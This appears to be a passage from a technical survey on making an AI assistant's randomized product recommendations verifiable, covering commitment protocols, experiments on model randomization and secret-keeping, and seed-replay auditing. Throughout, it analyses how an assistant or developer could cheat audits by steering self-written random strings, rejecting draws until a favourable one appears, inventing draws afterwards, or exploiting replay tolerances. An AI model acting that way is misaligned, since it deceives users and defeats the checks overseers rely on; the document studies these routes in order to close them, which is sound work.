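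In the 3/7 example the limit is zero, because the user never declines a sound product under the best policy. It can be much higher. In the earlier example where a trial unit is worth 2 and a full order 3, suppose 40% of products are sound. Under the best policy, users then buy a trial unit of two-thirds of sound products and eight-ninths of unsound ones, and nobody declines. If users also buy a trial unit when a report is missing, up to two-thirds of reports can fail without loss to the assistant, provided the policy draws correspondingly fewer "trial" reports.

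An assistant that has not seen the draw gains nothing by faking a failure to get a second attempt. But if the second attempt used a fresh menu, the user could pretend that nothing arrived the first time and open another entry. Two independent reports would tell her more than the policy intends, so both sides should store their original messages and resend them, which gives her the same entry again. Ambainis and colleagues similarly note that their more efficient version can be good enough if neither side can change anything between attempts.

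#### Unknown case lists

A user can only notice a missing report if she knows that the assistant assessed the product. Suppose the assistant has assessed 250 of the 1,000 products in a catalogue and publishes no list of them. It recommends 100 and withholds its reports on the other 150. Of the 900 products without a report, 225 are sound, all of them among the 750 that it never assessed. This 25% share is enough for users to keep buying trial units of products without a report, including the 150 that the assistant knows are unsound. Technical faults would have to destroy three-quarters of all reports to hide the withheld ones equally well, but it is common for most products in a catalogue to have no assessment.

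Numbering the cases solves this only if users also know where the list ends. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, studies a sender who can prove each result but cannot prove that it has disclosed everything. Under "continuous disclosure", a sender who shows one result must also show all earlier ones, but can leave out later ones. Similarly, a user who sees every case from 1 to 40 cannot tell whether there was a case 41. The developer could publish each day's final case number at a fixed time, before it learns that day's draws.

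#### Private redraws

A complete list doesn't help if the assistant can make draws that aren't on it. The assistant could test a product under several unlisted case numbers and then list only the one with a favourable draw, which has the same effect as the private redrawing described earlier. The drawing protocol prevents this by allowing only one outside value per product.

The seven-entry menu also resists practice runs, because the assistant cannot learn from them which entry the real user will open. But the user's report is convincing only to her, because a developer who wanted to advertise a recommendation could run the protocol with a friendly account until it returned "recommended" and publish that result. To prevent similar collusion between interviewers and respondents, Ambainis and colleagues propose that a central authority prepare the encrypted request and keep the chosen position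 secret from the interviewer. For stress tests, Azar suggests sending the result directly to depositors or to a public bulletin board.

#### Senders without a worst report

The rule for missing reports also assumes that the sender dislikes the same outcome in every state. In an example from Arieli and Stewart, half of all products are good, and the receiver adopts a product if it is at least two-thirds likely to be good. The sender earns 1 when the receiver declines, slightly more than 5/3 when it adopts a bad product, and slightly more than 2/3 when it adopts a good one. The sender's best committed policy is to recommend every good product and half of the bad ones.

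If the receiver declines whenever a report is missing, the sender will withhold its reports on good products, since it earns more when the receiver declines those. Hiding the draw does not prevent this, because good products always get a recommendation and the sender can refuse as soon as it learns that a product is good. The policy needs another means of enforcement, such as a payment for every refusal.

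If an assistant always wants more sales, numbering the cases and applying a strict rule for missing reports removes most of its reason to suppress a report. Hiding the draw helps most when failures are common and harmful, when the parties must be able to retry, or when the sender could otherwise redraw outside the list.

### Explaining a recommendation without seeing it

Hiding the report has a drawback that matters more for an AI assistant than for a bank regulator. People usually expect an assistant to explain its recommendation, and it has to see the recommendation to do so. The developer could put an explanation in each menu entry, so that the assistant writes a positive and a negative text before the user chooses. But the positive text for an unsound product must look exactly like one for a sound product. If the assistant praises sound products in more specific terms, the user can infer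 the state from the wording, and the policy stops working. If it writes equally specific praise for both, it has to invent reasons for unsound products. A fixed sentence such as "This product is recommended under the published policy" avoids both problems but doesn't give the user any reasons to judge the product by.

A conversation after the report creates a similar difficulty. When the user asks why the assistant recommended a product, her question reveals what she opened. The assistant can no longer suppress the report, but it can still talk her into or out of the purchase, and the proofs do not cover what it says then. The developer would have to restrict the assistant to fixed answers until she has acted. Her own device would also have to decrypt the entry, since a web page run by the developer could read the result before showing it to her. An assistant that places orders for her cannot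 work this way unless a separate program, which the developer does not control, opens the entry and decides whether to buy.

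## Experiments on AI models that randomize or announce a policy by themselves

All the protocols described so far rely on ordinary software to make the draw, keep the key and compute the hashes. An assistant in a chat window may have no such software. It can still write that it follows the 3/7 policy, that it picked a number at random and that the number was 0.2, but the user has no way to check these claims.

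The claim could be true, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software running it uses random numbers to pick one. A model would follow the policy exactly if it gave "recommended" a probability of 3/7 whenever the product was unsound. Several research groups have tested how close models come to this.

### Asking for a random answer

*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) asked 11 models for samples from 15 probability distributions, including a biased coin and the bell curve. In one version, a model wrote 1,000 samples in a single response. In the other, it received 1,000 separate requests for one sample each and could not see its earlier answers. A model passed if a correct sampler would miss the target by more at least 1% of the time.

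In single responses, the median model passed one of the 15 distributions, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, passed six. In separate requests, 10 of the 11 models passed none.

The test closest to a mixed report was a coin that should come up 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. In single responses, three models passed, and the worst model missed the correct share of ones by 16 percentage points. In separate requests, only Meta's Llama 4 Scout passed, with an error of 2 points. The other ten missed by 12 to 32 points, six of them by 31 or 32. A model that always answered 1 would miss by about 30 points, allowing for chance variation in the comparison sample, so these six probably gave the likelier answer almost every time. One of them, Google's Gemma 3, missed by 32 points at every temperature from 0.2 to 1.2. Temperature controls how readily a model picks less likely words, and changing it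 makes little difference when the model assigns one answer a probability close to 1.

Under the 3/7 policy, "not recommended" is the more likely report on an unsound product, so an assistant that always gave the more likely report would never recommend one. Its reports would be truthful, and the user would accept 30% of products instead of 60%. The announced policy would be false, but the error would benefit her.

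The error can also go the other way. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, asked four models for zeros and ones at 101 probabilities, with 100 requests for each. When the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, Llama 3.1 produced too many ones and missed the target by an average of 25 points. Stating the probabilities of both 0 and 1 halved the error. The best wording differed from model to model, and asking for longer written reasoning did not reliably help. Yet when Llama 3.1 saw 100 coin tosses from an ordinary program, it could usually rule out probabilities that did not fit them.

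A policy document is likely to say that the assistant recommends 3/7 of unsound products, which mentions only one of the two reports. If that wording led the assistant to recommend unsound products at a rate 25 percentage points too high, only 39% of recommended products would be sound.

Models probably do better when they draw many samples in a single response because they can use the earlier samples to correct an imbalance. An assistant usually reports on one product at a time, to different users, so results from separate requests are a better guide to how it would randomize in practice. Samples that compensate for earlier ones are also partly predictable, because a user who knew that the last few draws had been low would have reason to expect a high one.

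The bias also appears when the random choice is part of a longer text. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write medical multiple-choice questions, one per request, and told them to spread the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of the correct answers at C and 4.5% at A. In another task, the models described people for an image generator. 20% of those people should have been Hispanic, but GPT-4o described no Hispanic people in 1,000 attempts.

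More recent models don't clearly do better. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told seven models to choose at random among options with no reason to prefer any of them. They repeated each of 200 tasks 50 times and scored the results from 0 (always the same choice) to 1 (all options chosen equally often). On text tasks in English, Kimi K2.5 scored 0.78, GPT 5.1 scored 0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11. With two options, a score of 0.11 means making the same choice about 98.5% of the time. In Chinese, Kimi K2.5 scored only 0.18. However, Zheng and colleagues had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which the most successful remedies depend on.

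### Prompts that reduce the bias

An assistant that can run code can call a random number generator, which Zhao and colleagues describe as the usual practice. Researchers have also looked for prompts that get a model to randomize without code.

Xiao and colleagues propose verbalized rejection sampling, in which a program proposes an answer by a fair coin toss and the model decides whether to keep it. For the 3/7 policy, the program would propose either "recommended" or "not recommended". The model should keep every "not recommended" and three-quarters of the "recommended" proposals, and receive a new proposal whenever it rejects one. Out of 800 proposals, it would keep 400 "not recommended" and 300 "recommended", so 3/7 of the kept proposals are "recommended". With this method, Llama 3.1's average error fell from 20 points to 6, and the other three models also improved.

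The model still has to randomize, since it should keep a positive proposal with probability 3/4. But its errors matter less, because the program's coin supplies most of the randomness. If the model kept 85% of positive proposals instead of 75%, it would recommend about 46% of unsound products, only 3 percentage points too many.

Part of the improvement came from the wording of the prompt. When the proposal was always 1, so that the coin added nothing, Llama 3.1's error was still only 12 points. That low error was partly luck, because the model often left out a factor when calculating the probability of keeping the proposal. When Xiao and colleagues told it how to calculate this correctly, its error rose to 18 points without the coin but only to 7 with it. The outside coin therefore seems more dependable than the wording.

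In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) replace the coin with a prompt that tells the model to write a random string of characters and then use it to choose. In one common approach, the model adds up the characters' numerical codes and takes the remainder after dividing by the number of options. For the 3/7 policy, it could divide by seven and recommend an unsound product if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2. Misaki and Akiba prove that if the characters are independent and not too biased, the remainders become almost equally likely as the string gets longer.

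They tested five models and measured the error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. For a choice between two unequally likely options, the method reduced GPT-4o's score from 0.117 to 0.010 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.070 to 0.0015. If the odds are 70 to 30, a model that always gives the likelier answer scores 0.117, while a score of 0.010 means an error of roughly 12 percentage points and 0.0015 means about 5 points. Some of this error is chance. The method helped in 24 of the 25 visible comparisons across models and types of choice. The exception was QwQ-32B on a fair coin, which had already done well without the method.

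These remaining errors still matter in the product example because the 3/7 policy leaves the user exactly at her threshold. If the assistant recommended unsound products 5 percentage points too often, about 47% of recommended products would be sound, and she should decline them.

Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, found that the strings themselves are far from random. They asked six models for 1,000 strings of 16 characters, with each character drawn evenly from a set of 95. Every model clearly favoured some characters, and Kimi K2.5 used only 29 of the 95. Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with "K7mP9xQ2".

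The proposed remedy is to have the model write two strings, shuffle each one and compare them position by position. The model writes a 1 where the character in the first string has the higher character code and a 0 otherwise. The resulting bits, read as a binary fraction, give a draw between 0 and 1. If the model uses some characters more often than others, but equally so in both strings, neither string is more likely to have the higher code at a given position, so the shared bias largely cancels out.

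The table shows how evenly five models spread their draws between 0 and 1. It gives the largest gap between the share of draws below any point and the share expected below that point. With a correct generator, this gap would exceed 0.096 in only 5% of batches of 200 draws, the batch size Guo and colleagues used.

| Model | Direct request | One string | Two strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
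| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The gap is also an upper bound on the error at 3/7, so with two strings, the share of Claude Opus 4.6's draws below 3/7 could still be off by up to 14 percentage points. The method did best in 24 of 25 comparisons across five distributions. It also worked for placing the correct answers in multiple-choice questions. Qwen3.5-9B put 64% of them at C when asked directly, but between 24% and 26% at each letter with two strings. The tested models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

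How the model treats ties matters for a policy with a threshold. If the two characters in a position are the same, the model writes a 0, which makes the draw slightly too low on average. Suppose this happens in 5% of positions and the characters are otherwise independent. Each digit is then a 1 with probability 47.5%, and the draw falls below 3/7 about 46% of the time instead of 43%. A recommended product would be sound 48% of the time, again below the user's threshold. The assistant could avoid this by skipping tied positions.

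Most of the remaining error seems to come from the strings rather than the arithmetic. When Guo and colleagues replaced the model's strings with ones generated by a program, the draws became more even.

### Why a self-written string can still be a choice

These prompts help a model match the announced probabilities, but they don't stop it from choosing the result. The assistant already knows that a product is unsound when it writes its string, so it can choose the last character to produce either result. Suppose it adds up the character codes, divides by seven, and recommends the product if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2. If the codes of all the characters but the last leave a remainder of 4, ending the string in B, C or D (66, 67 or 68 in the standard character code) leads to a recommendation, and ending it in A or E (65 or 69) does not. An auditor who repeats the sum will find it correct in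 either case.

The two-string method is just as easy to steer. If the first string has the lower character in the first two positions after shuffling, the draw begins with two zeros and must be below 1/4. Guo and colleagues describe their procedure as fully auditable. An auditor can check each step of the arithmetic, but can't tell why the model wrote those characters or whether it tried other strings first. The researchers warn against using the method for security or where money is directly at stake, since someone who knows the system well enough could predict the strings.

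Verbalized rejection sampling has the same weakness, even though the random draws come from outside the assistant. The assistant can reject every "not recommended" proposal until it receives a "recommended" one. This is the redrawing problem, except that the procedure itself allows more draws. An assistant could do the same with a random number generator that it can call as often as it likes.

Misaki and Akiba had a model play rock-paper-scissors against programs that exploit patterns, and their prompt helped it mix its moves. Resisting prediction by an opponent is also a different problem from drawing honestly, because the model has a reason to be unpredictable in that game, whereas an assistant that earns money from every acceptance gains by choosing the result of the draw.

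Even if the model writes its string before it sees the product, it could still write one that leads to a low draw every time, and only a count over many cases would expose this. The version of the drawing protocol that adds an outside value to the assistant's number prevents the model from forcing a low draw this way.

A biased string would still be a poor secret in that protocol. If a user knows the outside value and can guess the string, she can work out the draw before she decides, and acceptance falls to 17%. The secret should therefore come from a program built to generate keys.

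### Whether a model has fixed its secret

An assistant may also say that it has already made its draw and will reveal it later. Hangman poses a similar problem, because the host picks a secret word and must answer every letter the player guesses according to that same word. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this.

In a standard chat, the model receives only the visible conversation each time it replies. In a word-guessing game, it may pick a word in its hidden reasoning, but the software discards that reasoning after the turn. Baldelli and colleagues prove that such a model cannot guarantee both that the word stays secret and that its answers all fit one fixed word. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "cat" and "cot", and the player guesses the letter A. The correct answer depends on which word the model picked, but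 the model now sees the same conversation in either case. It therefore has the same chance of saying yes for both words, so it will sometimes give the wrong answer for at least one of them.

The proof assumes that the secret can differ between conversations that look identical. A model that always picked "cat" could answer consistently, but a player who knew this would also know the secret word.

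To test models in practice, Baldelli and colleagues stopped each game after four turns and made several copies of the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked whether each of five candidates was the word. All five fitted the game so far, and one was the word the model had revealed. The model passed if it said yes to the revealed word and no to the other four. The table gives the share of 50 games that each model passed.

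| What the model could see | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| All its earlier hidden reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Private notes, updated when it chose to | 50% | 72% | 12% | 78% |
| Private notes, updated every turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

Without private memory, the models failed in different ways. GPT-OSS 120B often said yes to several words, while the smaller version tended to reject every candidate, including the word it had just revealed. Four existing memory systems for AI agents did no better than the conversation alone, scoring between 0% and 14%. These systems store and retrieve what appeared in the conversation, which never included the secret word. Private notes solved the problem for most models and usually took up fewer than 100 tokens (the word fragments that models process),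 about a tenth of the space needed for all the hidden reasoning.

Private notes helped less in a second task, in which the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness and a medical student asked about symptoms. With notes updated every turn, GPT-OSS 120B passed 96% of the time, but Qwen3 32B, which often revealed the illness, passed only 18% of the time.

The results suggest that an assistant without private memory may have no draw to reveal, even if it says it has made one. If the user asks for the number after seeing "recommended", the assistant has to generate one then. It can see both its report and the policy, so it can easily give a number below 3/7.

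Private memory lets an assistant keep a draw but does not bind the assistant to it. In the version with the best scores, the model rewrites all its notes every turn, so it could replace a draw of 0.6 with 0.2 without the user noticing. A model that passes the hangman test has kept its answers consistent with one word, but the test does not establish when or why the model chose that word.

### Hashes written without a tool

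A published hash would bind the assistant to its number only if the hash were correct. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, processes each block of data in 64 rounds of exact arithmetic, and a mistake in any round gives a completely different result. Language models make mistakes in much shorter calculations. Llama 3.1, for example, left out a factor in the coin-toss experiment, and Guo and colleagues warn that errors accumulate when weaker models compare characters and convert binary numbers. A hash that a model has written without running a program is therefore unreliable.

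A wrong hash looks just like a right one until the assistant tries to open it. If the assistant miscalculated the hash or made it up, nobody can feasibly find a number that matches it, so even an honest assistant will fail the check. A dishonest assistant can also refuse to open an inconvenient draw and blame an arithmetic mistake, and the user can't tell whether that is true.

An ordinary program should therefore compute the hash and store everything needed to open the commitment, since the model may not remember the number. The program should also generate the random string that hides the committed value. If the model writes that string and often starts it with the same eight characters, a user may be able to guess the rest and learn the state before she decides.

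### How people respond to a plan that may not bind

The value of an announced policy also depends on how its readers respond. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) studied this with 384 students who played as senders and receivers. The computer drew a ball at random from one red and two blue balls. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red.

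The sender first announced a plan that gave the probability of each message ("red", "blue" or no statement) for each colour. The sender then learned the colour and could privately change the plan. Depending on the session, the original plan determined the message with probability 20%, 80% or 100%, and the receiver knew this probability. She saw the original plan and the message, but not any change to the plan.

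This is almost the same as the product example, but with a prior probability of 1/3 instead of 30%. If the plan always binds, the sender's best choice is to say "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones. If it binds 80% of the time, the sender should plan to say "red" for only 3/8 of blue balls, because it will say "red" every time it is free to change the plan. Overall, half of the blue balls are still reported as red. If the plan binds less than half the time, the sender cannot persuade the receiver with any plan.

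The product example has a similar minimum. Suppose the assistant recommends every product whenever its policy does not bind. If the policy binds less than 4/7 of the time (about 57%), the user should decline every product, even if the assistant has promised to tell the truth.

Fréchette and colleagues ran the experiment under two rules. One let senders say anything, and the other let them only name the true colour or say nothing. The table gives the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess of a receiver who interprets the messages correctly. A value of 0 means the messages did not help her, and 1 means she always guessed right.

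| Chance that the plan binds | Senders could lie: theory | Observed | Senders could not lie: theory | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

When senders could lie, binding plans made their messages more informative, as the theory predicts. Most senders also broke their promises when they could. In the sessions where plans had an 80% chance of binding, the announced plans had an average correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.02 for the changed plans.

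Receivers also took into account the probability that the plan would bind. When the plan always bound, they were much more likely to guess red after a "red" message if the plan made that message informative. When it bound only 20% of the time, the plan had little effect on their guesses, apparently because they understood that the sender would probably be free to break it.

When senders could not lie, binding plans had the opposite effect. Without a binding plan, a sender with a red ball proves that it is red, so silence suggests that the ball is blue. With a binding plan, the sender can promise to stay silent for all red balls and half of the blue ones. The receiver will then guess red when she hears nothing, so she learns less than she would without the plan.

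In theory, the two rules lead to the same result when the plan always binds. In the experiment, however, messages were much more informative when senders could not lie, with a correlation of 0.77 compared with 0.34 when they could. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to senders who behave as if their plan did not bind even when it does. These senders reveal everything if they cannot lie and nothing useful if they can. Receivers also made mistakes, but the correlations in the table exclude those mistakes.

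If developers make similar mistakes, outside checks on the state record may help users more than enforcing the reporting policy. The evidence is indirect, because the senders were students playing for small sums and an AI developer could calculate its best policy exactly.

The experimenters also told the receivers how often the plan would bind, whereas a chat assistant's user who reads "I follow the 3/7 policy" has to estimate this herself. If she thinks the policy binds only half the time, she should decline every recommendation, even if the assistant always follows the policy. An honest assistant therefore gains nothing from announcing its policy unless it can also give her evidence that the policy binds.

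## Experiments on replaying an AI system's output from its seed

The software running a chat assistant could provide some of that evidence by recording how it picked each word. The software gets its random numbers from a seed, so an auditor with the same model, input and seed can repeat the run and check whether it produces the same report. Researchers have tested how well this replay works on real servers.

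### How a seed selects a token

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software then picks one token, and the probability of picking token i is proportional to e^(ℓᵢ/T), where ℓᵢ is the token's score and T is the temperature. Most modern serving software does this with the Gumbel-Max method, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiFR*. It adds a random number to each score and takes the token with the highest total:

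token = the i with the largest ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ.

To get each gᵢ, the software takes a number u between 0 and 1 from the seeded generator and computes −ln(−ln u). With noise from this distribution, each token is chosen with exactly its intended probability. The seed fixes all the noise, so the same scores and seed always give the same token.

Suppose a model is about to report on an unsound product, each report is a single token, and the temperature is 1. To follow the 3/7 policy, the score for "not recommended" must be ln(4/3), or about 0.288, higher than the score for "recommended", so let the scores be 0.288 and 0. If the seed gives noise of 0.9 for "recommended" and 0.5 for "not recommended", the totals are 0.9 and 0.788, and the model recommends the product. If the noise is 0.2 for "recommended" and 0.5 for "not recommended", the model doesn't recommend it.

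Some other software, including Hugging Face's, divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments and uses a single random number to pick one, as in the fixed rule described earlier. Both methods give the same probabilities, but they can turn the same seed into different reports, so a policy that relies on replay has to specify the method.

### Why the same seed can give different text

Replay is exact only if both runs compute the same scores. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds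 down to 1. In a 32-bit format, both orders give the same answer.

On a shared server, the order in which numbers are added depends on how many other people are using it. The server processes requests in batches, and the programs on its graphics processors (GPUs) divide the work according to batch size. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *CORUN* with a sum of four numbers. With one request, two processors compute a + b and c + d at the same time, and the program then adds the results. With four requests, there is enough work for each processor to compute whole sums, adding a, b, c and d in sequence.

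Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) concluded that the outputs of nearly all model services vary mainly because their load varies, whichever kind of chip they use (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results every time, so parallel hardware alone does not explain the variation.

In a widely quoted test from the same work, Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to the model Qwen3-235B with greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token and needs no random numbers. Karvonen and colleagues report that the runs produced 80 different outputs. According to Suiche, in *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, the outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged. A fixed seed could not have prevented the differences, because the software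 made no random choices.

#### The effect on one report

In the product example, suppose the noise is 0.785 for "recommended" and 0.5 for "not recommended". Adding the noise to the scores gives totals of 0.785 and 0.788, so the model should report "not recommended". If rounding raises the first score by 0.01, its total becomes 0.795 and the report changes to "recommended".

Such near ties are rare. If an error of ε favours "recommended", the probability of that report becomes

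1 / (1 + (4/3)e^(−ε)).

This is 42.86% without an error and 43.10% with an error of 0.01, so the error changes the report in about 0.24% of draws, or one in 410.

Errors can be larger than 0.01. Yuan and colleagues show two runs of the same model at the point where they diverge. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, both were almost exactly 46.65%. The difference between the two words' scores changed by about 0.125 from one run to the other. A shift of that size would change a 3/7 report in about 3% of draws.

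If rounding pushes the scores up as often as down, the assistant still recommends about 3/7 of unsound products. Rounding mainly harms the audit, because an honest assistant sometimes fails ordinary replay, whereas it always passes under the drawing protocol described earlier, barring software faults.

A replay is more likely to differ from the original if the assistant writes a long analysis before its report. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions usually agreed for hundreds of tokens, but quickly diverged after the first difference. Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One small reasoning model's score on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations, and the length of an answer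 typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit arithmetic, neither varied on that test, although higher precision does not guarantee identical results in general.

### Making every run identical

One way to make replay exact is to use batch-invariant kernels, which are GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A post on OpenAI's community forum summarizing Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that these kernels produced the same completion on every run but increased the time for one task from 26 seconds to 42, a slowdown of 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same figure for the original kernels and an average slowdown of 34.35% for its own version. That version also accepts a separate seed for each request, so it works at temperatures above zero.

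The slowdown depends on the model and the workload. Gond and colleagues found that a server running a small model processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second. Zhao, Yang and colleagues found losses of up to 74% with three much larger models. The kernels also slow down other requests on the same server. In one test by Gond and colleagues, only one of 11 requests needed a reproducible answer, but the server's total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

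#### LLM-42

LLM-42 avoids most of this slowdown by checking only the requests that need it. The server first generates tokens the usual fast way. It then recomputes them in blocks of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order. If a token differs, the server replaces it, discards everything after it and continues from there. The user sees only tokens that have passed this check. In the test with 11 requests, the server produced 911 tokens per second.

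Even when every request needed a reproducible answer, the server had to recompute at most 11% of tokens. These tests used one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on H100 GPUs. When the server discards tokens, it recomputes the block with the same seed, so the assistant does not get a new draw.

#### CoRun

CoRun keeps the fast kernels and fixes the batch size instead. It processes each prompt separately, then pads every later batch to 256 requests with dummy entries. On three large models, it processed 15% to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant kernels. It works best on busy servers, because a server with only one real request uses most of its computation on dummy entries.

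Zhao, Yang and colleagues prove that other people's requests cannot change the output as long as the hardware, software and model stay the same. They also ran 32 prompts per model, each alone and in a batch of 32, and every token and its probability matched exactly. Matching probabilities is a stricter test than matching words, but the answers were at most eight tokens long. In the earlier measurement, the texts differed only after 102 tokens, so a longer test would be more convincing.

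#### EigenAI

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service that fixes the GPU type, the driver and all the software. In the company's own tests, 10,000 runs on H100 GPUs gave identical results, and answers took 1.8% longer. This slowdown is much smaller than with the other methods, but the company used different software and a different baseline, so the figures are not directly comparable.

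Runs on an A100 never matched runs on an H100, but the comparison covered the scores as well as the text, and the scores differed by only about 10⁻⁷. An error of that size would change a 3/7 report in about one draw in 40 million. The text may therefore have matched in most cases, but the runs still fail a check for exact equality. An auditor needs the same type of GPU as the provider, and CoRun has the same restriction. To replay a report years later, she also needs someone to have kept a working copy of the whole system.

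EigenAI also penalizes mismatches. The operator puts down a deposit and signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the answer. Anyone can then demand a rerun within a fixed period, and the operator loses the deposit if a committee cannot reproduce the answer. Cheating pays only if

(1 − π)G > πS,

where π is the chance of a challenge, G is the gain from cheating and S is the deposit at risk. If an improper recommendation earns $1 and 1% of reports face a challenge, the operator must stand to lose more than $99.

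### Accepting small differences

Karvonen and colleagues instead allow for rounding. Their test, Token-DiFR, measures how far each token is from the one the seed should have produced. The auditor feeds the input and the provider's complete answer into her own copy of the model, which gives her the scores at every position in a single pass. An early difference does not spoil later comparisons because she always uses the provider's preceding text.

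She then adds the noise from the seed and finds the token that wins in her calculation. If that token is a and the provider's token is b, the test score is

(ℓₐ + T·gₐ) − (ℓ_b + T·g_b).

The test score is zero if the tokens match. In the near tie above, an honest provider whose rounding error led to "recommended" would score 0.003. A provider that wrote "recommended" despite noise of 0.2 and 0.5 would score 0.588. The auditor caps very large scores and averages over many tokens.

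Karvonen and colleagues generated about a million tokens for each of nine configurations of three models. Overall, more than 98% of tokens matched on replay when the provider was honest. For the two smaller models, the rate was about 99% on all the hardware and software tested. For Qwen3-30B, it was nearly 100% when both sides used the same setup. It fell to 97% when the provider used A100 GPUs and the auditor an H200, and to 95% when the provider used Hugging Face's software.

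A provider using the wrong seed still matched on 76% to 85% of tokens, so these rates are less impressive than they look. At most points in ordinary text, one candidate is so likely that almost any noise selects it. But two independent seeds agree on a 3/7 report only 25/49 (51%) of the time. Rounding also matters most when a choice is nearly even. If mismatches from honest providers increase in the same proportion as wrong-seed mismatches, a 3% mismatch rate in ordinary text from Qwen3-30B implies about 10% for 3/7 reports.

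The table shows how many tokens the test needed for Qwen3-30B when honest providers used various GPU setups. The measure is the chance that a batch from a faulty provider gets a higher average than a batch from an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Fault | 1 token | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.57 | 0.9999 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model compressed to 4 bits | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
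| Stored intermediate values compressed to 8 bits | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

When both sides used the same setup, the test detected even the smallest faults within a few thousand tokens. It also works better than a check that ignores the seed and only measures how likely the provider's words were. A provider can defeat that check by adjusting the temperature. The check would also be useless for a single mixed report, because both possible reports are likely.

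#### One token that matters

These results concern whole batches, whereas a mixed report depends on one token. An assistant could use the seed for 299 tokens of explanation but not for the word "recommended", which would barely change the average. Karvonen and colleagues tested a similar fault, in which the software picked 1% of tokens at random from the top two, regardless of the model's scores. On Qwen3-30B, the average did not reveal the fault, but a version of the test that kept only the largest differences detected it within 10,000 tokens.

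An auditor of product reports knows which token matters and can test it alone, but she has to decide how large a difference to accept. Suppose she accepts any difference within the range that covers 99.9% of honest tokens in the experiments, leaving out the few that the model's filters excluded. An assistant that knows this tolerance can recommend an unsound product whenever "recommended" is close enough to winning to fall within it. The formula for rounding errors applies here, with the tolerance in place of ε.

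| Model and provider's hardware | Tolerance | Unsound products recommended, at most | Recommended products that are sound, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, same GPU setup as the auditor | 0.01 | 43.1% | 49.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, A100 | 0.12 | 46% | 48% |
| Qwen3-30B, A100 | 4.02 | 98% | 30% |

In the last row, the tolerance is so wide that the assistant can recommend almost everything. Qwen3-30B sends each token through only some of its parts, and differences in this routing may explain why it varies more between setups. To check a single report from such a model, the auditor needs matching hardware or one of the exact methods.

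Karvonen and colleagues also propose Activation-DiFR, which compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations. It can detect 4-bit compression of the model within two tokens. It does not check the random draw, so a provider can write any text, run the model on it and produce a perfect record.

### What a matching replay leaves open

A replay confirms that a report follows from its seed, but it will succeed whichever seed the developer used. The developer could search for a seed that produces the report it wants with almost no effort, because only the noise changes between attempts. The seed therefore has to come from a joint procedure such as the drawing protocol.

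Even with a properly chosen seed, a developer may be able to redraw the report. The software usually takes new random numbers from the seed for each token, so adding a sentence before the report makes the report use later numbers. The developer could try several openings for the same product and keep the one that leads to a recommendation. To prevent this, the developer has to fix the entire input and the position of the report before the outside value arrives.

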